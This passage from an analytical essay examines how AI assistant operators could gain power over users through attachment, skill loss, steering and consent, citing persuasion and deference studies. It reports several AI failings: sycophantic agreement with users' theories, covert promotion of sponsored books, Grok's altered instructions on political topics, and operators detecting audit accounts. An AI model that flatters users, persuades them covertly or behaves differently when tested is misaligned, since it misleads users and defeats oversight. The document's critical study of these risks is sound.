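Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, tested a broader group in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less time with other people. But participants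 chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

The assigned conditions had mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't test whether participants would refuse to switch to a different one. It gives some reason to watch heavy users, but doesn't show that an ordinary user becomes attached within a month.

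The best evidence that attachment matters for a general-purpose assistant comes from OpenAI's decisions. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's personality, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one person who compared the update to an unwanted breakup. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

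These users were attached to GPT-4o rather than to OpenAI, and the company's decision gave them a reason to leave, but no competitor could offer them that model. They badly wanted something that only one supplier had, which in Emerson's terms is the strongest form of dependence. They also showed that dependent people can win concessions by complaining together, at least for a few months.

### Skills that people stop using

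Joanne may also need an assistant more because she can do less without one. The best controlled studies show this most clearly for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on maths practice problems than students who had none, but 17 per cent worse than them on a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm.

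*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found something similar among adults. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, and in a quiz straight afterwards it averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

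These people failed to learn something new, whereas Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of an existing skill among experienced doctors. The doctors worked at four centres in Poland, where some colonoscopies used AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

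Losing a skill doesn't usually tie a user to a particular company. If Joanne forgets how to write a cover letter, a competitor's assistant can write it for her. Like Tocqueville's factory worker, she would need a supplier but could choose which one. Lost skill therefore gives each operator little extra power while competitors remain, but much more if they all worsen their terms together or only one is left. Losing the ability to compare advice, however, could tie her to her current operator, because she might not notice that its terms had changed.

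### How to measure whether people can leave

The studies of data, attachment and skill each examine one possible obstacle to leaving, but none measures how many users leave or how many would leave if it were easier. A low switching rate would be hard to interpret, because users might stay either because they are satisfied or because leaving is too difficult.

If Google brings its import tool to Europe, researchers could test whether it leads more people to switch assistants. They could compare how many Europeans move from ChatGPT to Gemini before and after the launch, and use Americans, who already have the tool, as a comparison group over the same months. They would need data from the operators, and a popular new model released at the same time could distort the results. An operator could get a clearer answer by offering the tool to a random half of its new customers. If 2 per cent would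 switch completely in a month without the tool and 3 per cent with it, about 4,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott and colleagues offered to pay Google users to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33 per cent preferred to keep using Bing afterwards. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine without paying them to try Bing, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that many people stayed with Google because they had never tried Bing properly, rather than because switching was hard.

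A similar experiment could ask people like Joanne how much money they would want to use another assistant for three months. Half of them would take their full history with them and half would start with nothing. The experiment could also record how long people take to work as well with the new assistant as they did with the old one, a measure Brcic suggests. The payments people demand would give a rough estimate of *s*. If those who kept their history asked for much less, lost data would be the main obstacle, and better portability rules would take away much of the operator's power. If both groups asked for about the same large sum, the obstacle would be attachment, habit or a belief that the old assistant was better, and a right to move data would do little about these.

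## Whether the operator can steer what users believe and decide

Joanne's ability to switch assistants protects her only if she can tell when she has a reason to switch. If her assistant's operator could change her mind about the school levy without her noticing, she wouldn't think to try a competitor. Steering here means that the operator deliberately shifts what users believe or choose, to serve ends that aren't the users' own. No published study has documented an operator doing this and measured the effect on its users' votes. But researchers have studied how people rely on assistants, and have run large experiments on how much a model can influence people when instructed to.

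### Deference, unintended influence and steering

People often cite the same studies as evidence of three different things: deference, unintentional influence and steering by the operator. Joanne defers to her assistant if she asks it whether to forgive her brother and simply does what it says. The assistant influences her unintentionally if it makes a levy sound attractive because of something in its training that nobody chose. The operator steers her if somebody at the company changes the assistant to get users to support the levy.

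Deference, unintended influence and steering could all look the same to Joanne, who reads an answer and acts on it, but researchers need different evidence to identify each one. They can see deference in what users ask and how readily they accept the reply. To find unintended influence, they have to compare people's views before and after ordinary conversations. To establish steering, they would have to show that the operator changed the assistant in order to influence users, and that the change worked. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people provide evidence only about whether such a change would work.

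### Deference in 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of deference so far. It covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered. Nor is someone who defers to an adviser, unless doing so leaves her with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that aren't really hers. In an Anthropic example close to Joanne's case, Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the applicant isn't sure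 of and leaves out what really motivates her, and she sends it as written.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers measured only the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out conversations with little such potential, such as most coding. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for distorted beliefs meant, for example, that the assistant had confirmed a delusion. A severe rating for actions meant the user had handed over many decisions across different parts of life. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

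Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

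Beliefs most often went wrong through flattery. Users offered a theory, often about what somebody else was thinking, and Claude emphatically agreed. Invented facts were much less common. Some users sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. There were signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking advice don't tell the adviser.

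To look for changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. People may have been relying on Claude more, or different people may have been leaving ratings, or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about.

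Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. An operator that trained its assistant to get good ratings could therefore unintentionally increase this kind of deference. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's training systems neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

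The study covers one company's assistant, looks at each conversation separately, and uses Claude to assess Claude's own conversations. It measures the potential for harm, not how many people were harmed or whether they would have done better getting advice elsewhere, such as from a friend. Anthropic concludes that users mostly give up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude doesn't push them. The transcripts support this, though the conclusion suits the company, which trained Claude to be accommodating. These findings are not evidence of steering, but they suggest that an operator who wanted to steer users would find some who need very little persuading.

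### Influence that nobody asked for

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI models influence voters when they are told to discuss politics but given no instruction to persuade. Before the 2024 presidential election, 935 registered American voters each exchanged five rounds of messages with one of three models. Voters divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Donald Trump before and after the conversation. Biden's lead in voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

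This resembles Hall's finding that models directed left-wing Japanese voters to the Communist Party, but here the researchers measured the effect on people. The models date from 2024 and the voters knew they were in a study, so the shift may not be the same size with today's assistants. But the result makes steering harder to identify. If Joanne's assistant leans towards the levy, that could come from its training data, and the operator could truthfully say that it never told the assistant to favour the levy.

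### What models can do when told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A model that simply tried to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

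One release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another of about the same size, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. So a company can make its assistant considerably more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The other, more reassuring finding is that giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1. That counts against the idea that an assistant's memory makes it much more persuasive. But the models had at most a person's starting opinion, her explanation of it and nine facts such as her age and party. Joanne's assistant has months of her conversations, and nobody has tested how much that adds.

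*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections in 2025, according to Scientific American. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

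Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. In the United States, stated votes moved less than these ratings. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation in her favour, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one in his favour. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, but Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 when the researchers told the model not to use facts.

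The largest shift came in a smaller experiment the team ran on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This matters for Joanne's ballot because most voters have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a school levy or two unfamiliar judges.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included debating champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive than AI.

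AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no bearing on whether people felt their partner had made things up. If that holds outside the laboratory, users can't protect themselves just by staying alert for lies.

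In a separate test, people could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could benefit the companies that supply it even if every campaign had equal access to it. Those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. An operator could do this without deceiving anyone, for example by helping Joanne write a strong letter against the levy and giving her neighbour a weak one in favour of it.

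### Sponsored recommendations

In the experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* revisited, most of the 23 models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight when gently told to. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people would follow such advice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue and let them keep it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time.

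| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

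What the chatbot said mattered more than the fact that people were choosing through a chatbot. Putting sponsored books first in the chat was not clearly more effective than putting them first in a search, but when the chatbot argued for them, the rate at which people chose them nearly tripled. A label and a warning, the usual remedies for advertising, made too little difference to distinguish from chance.

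Hiding the persuasion lowered sales of the promoted books by a third, but it also left only about 15 per cent of people suspecting any bias. An operator that feared being caught might accept the lower sales.

Choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and one book may suit a reader about as well as another. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no less likely than others to keep the book. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 in 100 switched to the dollar. The chatbot might be much less successful at persuading someone to take a job they didn't want.

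### Grok's instructions and ChatGPT's advertisements

Operators have already changed assistants centrally in ways that could influence what users believe. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's assistant, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had made similar claims. xAI said somebody had altered Grok's standing instructions without authorisation early that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. It didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, require review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

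If xAI's account is right, one person with access could change what Grok told all its users overnight, without the company having decided to steer them. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so out of place. Earlier, in February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. Nobody would have found that instruction by reading Grok's answers one at a time, because they don't list the sources Grok ignored. Neither case shows how many people changed their minds.

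Advertising gives an operator a steadier motive. Altman once called the combination of advertisements and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said the advertisements would be clearly labelled, appear below the answer and not influence it. It also said it wouldn't sell users' data or show advertisers their conversations, and would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Users could turn off personalisation. Under that policy, Joanne might see an advertisement under her question about washing machines, but shouldn't see one under her questions about her heart or the levy.

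These rules matter because they exclude what worked best in the book experiment. An advertisement below an independent answer is more like a shop window than like a chatbot that argues for the sponsor. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of tests for advertisements in AI answers, similarly argues that separating advertisements from answers keeps the sponsor from influencing the information people use to decide. It also describes a temptation to put the advertisement inside the answer, where it may read smoothly until somebody labels it, and then feel intrusive.

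But OpenAI sets these rules and can change them. The rules also don't prevent advertising from influencing the assistant more slowly. If advertisers pay more to appear beside some conversations than others, OpenAI has a reason to prefer an assistant that encourages the more lucrative ones, even if no advertiser ever changes an answer.

### From small shifts to an election

Suppose 150 million people vote in an American presidential election and 60 per cent of them use the same assistant. If the assistant leads 1 per cent of its users to switch from one candidate to the other, it moves 0.9 million votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1.8 million, or 1.2 per cent of all votes cast.

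American presidential elections depend on individual states, where fewer votes can decide the result. In 2020 Biden won Wisconsin by about 20,700 votes out of 3.3 million. Under the same assumptions, the margin would have shifted by almost 40,000 votes, enough to reverse the result.

However, 1 per cent of all users is a high estimate, because many people never ask an assistant about an election. Suppose a third of users do ask, the operator slants every answer they get, and 2 per cent of them switch, which is close to the American result in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that only a third of the effect lasts until election day. The assistant would then move 200,000 votes nationally and change the margin by 400,000. In Wisconsin the margin would change by about 8,800, and Biden would still have won. Even this may be too high, because an undecided voter who picks a candidate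 changes the margin by one vote, not two.

Whether the operator could change an election result depends on details that nobody has measured, especially how many voters ask the assistant about it and how close to the election they ask. The operator could have more effect by concentrating on close states. The result of a school levy vote might be even easier to change, because voters know less about it and fewer people are arguing for the other side.

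### Reasons to doubt that steering would work

The effects of a single conversation fade. A published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* says that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their British participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

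An assistant can talk to the same person every week, which might keep the effect from fading, but repetition wouldn't necessarily make it much larger. If one slanted conversation a month moved 2 per cent of users, and a third of the effect survived from each month to the next, the total would level off at 3 per cent of users. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up like this, or whether people come to trust the assistant more or get tired of hearing the same thing.

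The experiments also gave AI favourable conditions. The researchers paid people to talk about politics for several minutes, and participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results might not carry over to real political settings. Getting voters to pay attention is usually the hard part of a campaign. An assistant's operator has less of this problem than a campaign using a chatbot, because users already come to the assistant with questions. But they may want a two-line answer, and AI persuades best when it can make dozens of claims.

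Researchers also disagree about whether AI persuades people better than existing campaign methods. David Rand, who worked on the Nature study, told Scientific American that the effect it found in the United States was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two directly and found no consistent evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A changed opinion also doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that this was their aim. They had some success, but the models that changed opinions most weren't reliably the ones that got people to act.

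People also hear from other sources, which probably explains some of the fading. If Joanne's union, local paper and neighbours all oppose the levy, their influence competes with her assistant's. They protect her less if they rely on the same assistant, which is part of what Hadshar means by epistemic interference.

Finally, users might notice the bias and discount it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. The book experiment suggests that few people notice bias without help. But if an operator steers millions of people, any one of them, or a journalist, competitor or employee, could discover the instruction and publish it, and the operator could then lose the trust that made steering possible.

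These doubts apply mostly to changing minds through argument. An operator can also influence users by withholding information. If the assistant never shows Joanne a vacancy, it doesn't have to persuade her of anything, the effect doesn't fade, and she will learn of the job only if she sees it elsewhere. None of these experiments measured the effects of withholding information, so they may understate an operator's power over her job search even if they overstate its power over her vote.

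### What audits could settle

An auditor testing for political slant may have no payment to switch off, but she can change the details of a question. She could invent two judicial records, attribute one to a Democrat and the other to a Republican, and ask the assistant to compare the candidates. Then she could swap the party labels and ask again. If the assistant's verdict follows the party label rather than the record, it is biased, even if nobody can say what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

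An auditor who asked the assistant the same questions every day would catch sudden changes. Suppose the assistant speaks favourably of school levies in 50 per cent of its answers, and one morning this rises to 52 per cent. The auditor would need roughly 10,000 answers from before the change and 10,000 from after it to have a good chance of detecting it. A shift that affected only levies would be hard to explain as a general update to the model.

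To find omissions, the auditor could give the assistant a fixed set of vacancies and applicants and check which jobs it leaves out. She would also need accounts with different histories, because an operator might steer only users who rely heavily on the assistant or live in a state with a close election. The operator might also detect the test accounts and treat them fairly, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Comparing the test results with conversations donated by real users would make such special treatment harder to hide.

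Such tests can show that an assistant favours one side, but not why. To find out why, an auditor would need a dated record of every change to the assistant's instructions and training, and who approved it. Publishing the instructions, as xAI promised, would help only partly, because a company can also train a slant into the model without putting it in the instructions.

A test of the assistant also can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. To find out, a researcher could give some volunteers an assistant that an auditor had checked for balance, let others keep their usual one, and compare how their opinions changed over a year. If the two groups ended the year with similar views, there would be much less reason to fear political steering through today's assistants. A lasting difference would show that the usual assistant was influencing people, and the record of changes to the assistant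 could help show whether anyone intended that. Sharma and colleagues' findings need the same kind of follow-up, with interviews to find out whether people later regretted the decisions they had handed over.

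## Whether consent makes the arrangement legitimate

Suppose auditors tested Joanne's assistant for a year and found no sign that its operator had steered anyone. The operator would still hold her history and could change the assistant at any time. If somebody objected, the operator would probably reply that she had agreed to the arrangement.

Consent can matter a great deal because, as *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) explains, people who consent release others from duties. The legal scholar Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Guests would have a duty to stay out of a host's house if she hadn't invited them.

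### What valid consent needs

Medicine has some of the most developed rules on consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the ethos among doctors shifted in the twentieth century from "doctor knows best" to putting patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in research. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the usual conditions for consent: the person must be capable of deciding for herself, agree voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising.

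Surgery is over in an afternoon, but Joanne may use an assistant for decades while its operator keeps changing what it does. For her consent to make the arrangement legitimate, she needs to know roughly what she is agreeing to, have an alternative if she refuses, and be able to withdraw later.

### The case for taking users at their word

Joanne is an adult who needed a job, tried a popular service and got what she wanted from it. She can read and delete things her assistant remembers, set rules for what an agent may do on its own, or close her account. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such choices in *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual* (1859). He wrote that a person whose conduct affects nobody else's interests should have "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the consequences".

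Her defenders can add that a demanding standard of consent would invalidate many ordinary agreements. People take out mortgages without reading every page and agree to surgery without understanding anaesthetics. If ignorance made those agreements worthless, somebody else would have to make the decisions for them. That might be an official with interests of his own, or a professor who is better protected from bad agreements than they are. The standard would then create the kind of guardian Tocqueville described, which some of its supporters most fear.

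Solove accepts much of this, although he has a low opinion of most consent to data use. Some people like trading their data for discounts, and he thinks respecting them means leaving room for choices that are bad or poorly informed. This is a strong argument against forbidding Joanne to use an assistant. It does less to justify the operator's conduct, because she can agree to let an assistant look for jobs without agreeing to everything the operator might do with what the assistant learns.

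### What users know about what they agree to

Much of what ChatGPT remembers is information that users never asked it to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper by Abhisek Dash and colleagues for the 2026 ACM Web Conference, analysed chat histories donated by 80 regular users in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. For 96 per cent of these memories, the researchers detected no request to remember anything in the message that led ChatGPT to save the memory.

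Most of the 52 per cent of memories with psychological content recorded a wish or goal, though one recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. About 28 per cent of all memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 per cent contained data that the law specially protects, such as facts about health. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35 per cent of the participants, although OpenAI said it had trained the system not to store sensitive details unless users asked.

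The 96 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers looked for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed requests phrased differently, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in languages other than English. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the personal data, and human checkers agreed with it only 74 per cent of the time. The study also covers only the notes that ChatGPT saved, not the broader profile that OpenAI now builds in the background.

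Most of the notes were accurate. GPT-4o classified 77 per cent as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had written, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that he liked Nirvana. But even when a note is accurate, the user may not have agreed to it. If Joanne tells a pharmacist about her heart, she hasn't given him permission to keep a file on her.

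OpenAI can answer that it tells users in its help pages that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and that they can delete them. Dash and colleagues suggest warning people as they type, using a tool that spots a sensitive detail and offers a less personal question. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", it might suggest asking for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 questions, human checkers thought about nine in ten of the reworded versions still got a useful answer. Joanne could ask what causes a flutter in the chest without saying that she has one, though a good answer may depend on her age and history.

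### Why more information may not be enough

Privacy law often gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of sharing it. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that this is too much to expect of them, partly because the harms build up across many separate decisions. Joanne might reasonably see no harm in telling her assistant her monthly budget, the date her depot closes or how many employers have turned her down. Together, these facts would let an operator estimate the lowest salary she would accept.

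In *Murky Consent*, Solove collects evidence that better notices won't solve the problem. Making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1 per cent. In another study, simpler privacy notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them. In a third study, all 122 leading websites reserved the right to change their terms. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he still doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

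More settings can add to the user's burden. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* argues that companies use the appeal of personal control to shift risk onto people who are badly placed to judge it. If Joanne connected an agent to 12 apps with four settings each, she would face 48 choices, and the operator could say she had chosen every default she left unchanged.

Notices may still be worth having. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* argues that even flawed disclosure can support people's control over their data, as long as nobody treats it as a way to get their consent. A published policy also lets journalists and regulators hold the operator to what it says, even if Joanne never opens it.

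Solove would have the law treat most consent to data use as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none. Joanne's click would give the operator a weak and limited permission that a regulator could declare invalid. The operator would have to obtain consent fairly and make it harder to give as the risks grew. It would also have to put her interests before its own, and it couldn't use her data in ways she wouldn't reasonably expect, or expose her or society to unreasonable risk. She probably wouldn't expect a question about her heart to affect which jobs she sees, so the operator couldn't justify this by citing a paragraph in its terms.

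This seems to describe what Joanne did better than either "she agreed" or "she didn't". But if the legal duties largely determine which terms are good enough for her, it is odd to say that her consent makes those terms legitimate. Solove compares his approach to the regulation of medicines and cars, where people choose among products that have met a minimum standard. He also wants companies to feel permanently uncertain about what they may do. A large operator can hire lawyers to deal with that uncertainty much more easily than a small one can.

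### Whether there is a real alternative

Having few alternatives doesn't always make consent invalid. A patient with appendicitis has little choice but surgery, and her consent is still valid. The surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis and has strict duties towards her. Joanne's operator didn't close her depot either. But if it knows how badly she needs work and charges her more for that reason, it is exploiting her lack of options.

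Mill's case for free markets also depends on buyers having alternatives. In *On Liberty*, he says that trade affects society, so society has the authority to regulate it. But he thinks governments should leave sellers alone, because buyers' freedom to go elsewhere does more than price controls to keep goods cheap and well made. This argument doesn't support leaving a seller alone when buyers can't go elsewhere.

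Going elsewhere can mean using another assistant or doing without one, and the second option may get worse even if Joanne's operator does nothing. Suppose employers begin to expect ten tailored applications a week because assistants have made them easy to write. Joanne could refuse to use any assistant, but she would get fewer interviews. Even if she could choose freely between two companies' terms, she would have no real choice about whether to accept terms of that sort.

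As Solove explains, consent isn't valid under the EU's GDPR if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. Regulators also presume that consent isn't free when a company requires users to accept uses of their data that the service doesn't need. But an operator that markets its assistant as knowing its users well can argue that the service needs nearly everything they say. The operator may also be able to process data without consent, because the GDPR allows five other legal grounds, such as carrying out a contract with the user.

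### Mill's slavery contract and the power to withdraw

Mill generally thought people should be free to make their own bargains, but he made an exception for a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should refuse to enforce it, because freedom can't include the freedom to give it up. Mill valued voluntary choice because it is evidence that what a person chooses is at least bearable to him, and because a person's good is usually best served by letting him pursue it in his own way. Someone who sells himself gives up every later choice, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His remaining a slave is also no evidence that he wants to be one, because he can't leave.

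Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, applies a similar argument to AI. He imagines people who can still want things but can get them only through machines, and calls this a kind of enslavement. Even if they chose it, he says, they wouldn't have given truly informed consent, and others should stop them as they would stop someone selling himself into slavery. He accepts that people already depend on fire and electricity, but thinks depending on something else's intelligence is different because it keeps them from growing up.

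Joanne, by contrast, handed over one task at a time and signed no contract for life. Her arrangement is closer to a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to sign papers or manage money on another person's behalf. The person who grants it can limit it to certain tasks and, while of sound mind, cancel it, which ends the agent's authority to act for them. People use such documents when they go abroad or fall ill, and we don't usually think of them as having sold themselves.

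The comparison with a power of attorney also suggests how delegation could go wrong. Traditionally, the power lapsed if the person who gave it lost the mental capacity to manage her affairs, because she could no longer supervise or dismiss the agent. Modern forms often stay in force, which is useful for people with dementia but leaves them more exposed to a dishonest agent. Someone who has stopped checking her AI assistant's advice still has her mental capacity, but if she can no longer tell good advice from bad, she can't make much use of her right to cancel.

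Mill's slave gives up his freedom in one moment, when somebody could warn him. A person who delegates gradually may never face such a moment. She might let an assistant summarise her post, then answer it, then pay the bills that come in it, each time for good reasons. After ten years, leaving could be impractical, although she never agreed to an arrangement she couldn't leave. Mill's argument would then apply in a weaker form, because her staying would no longer be good evidence that she wants to stay. An operator can therefore strengthen its claim to her consent by making it easier to leave.

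Permissions that expire would give people regular chances to reconsider. Joanne's approval of household purchases, for instance, might run out in March unless she renewed it. But a dozen permissions that expired every three months would produce 48 requests a year, and she would soon approve them without reading them. Solove calls this consent fatigue. He also describes how Congress once made consent easier to give. American law had required video companies to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed what she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress let a single agreement cover everything she watched for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran warned that people would disclose things they would have kept private if asked each time. As a compromise, the assistant could renew small permissions automatically and ask Joanne again only about those that would be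 hard to undo.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent also normally affects only future uses of data. If Joanne lived in Dublin, she could stop her operator from using her conversations any further, but that wouldn't undo a job search that had already relied on them.

### Wants that the arrangement has shaped

Even when someone can leave an arrangement easily and still stays, which seems to be the best evidence of consent there is, her wish to stay may itself be a product of the arrangement. Philosophers call such a wish an adaptive preference. Their standard example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the philosopher Jon Elster described this in 1983 as an unconscious way of relieving the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. The fox would say that nobody had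 deprived him of anything, but his no longer wanting the grapes doesn't justify keeping them out of his reach.

In ten years, Joanne might say that she doesn't care how the school board spends its money and is happy to let the assistant deal with it. She may have learned that school budgets bore her, or she may have lost interest because she no longer felt able to follow them. An operator that took her contentment as proof of consent could be relying on a preference its own product helped create. User ratings have the same weakness, since users tended to rate conversations higher when they had more potential to disempower them.

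This argument can easily discredit too many preferences, because every preference has a cause. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones by how the person appraises them. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has adapted to her circumstances. If she knows how that happened and is glad of it, nobody should tell her that this love isn't really hers.

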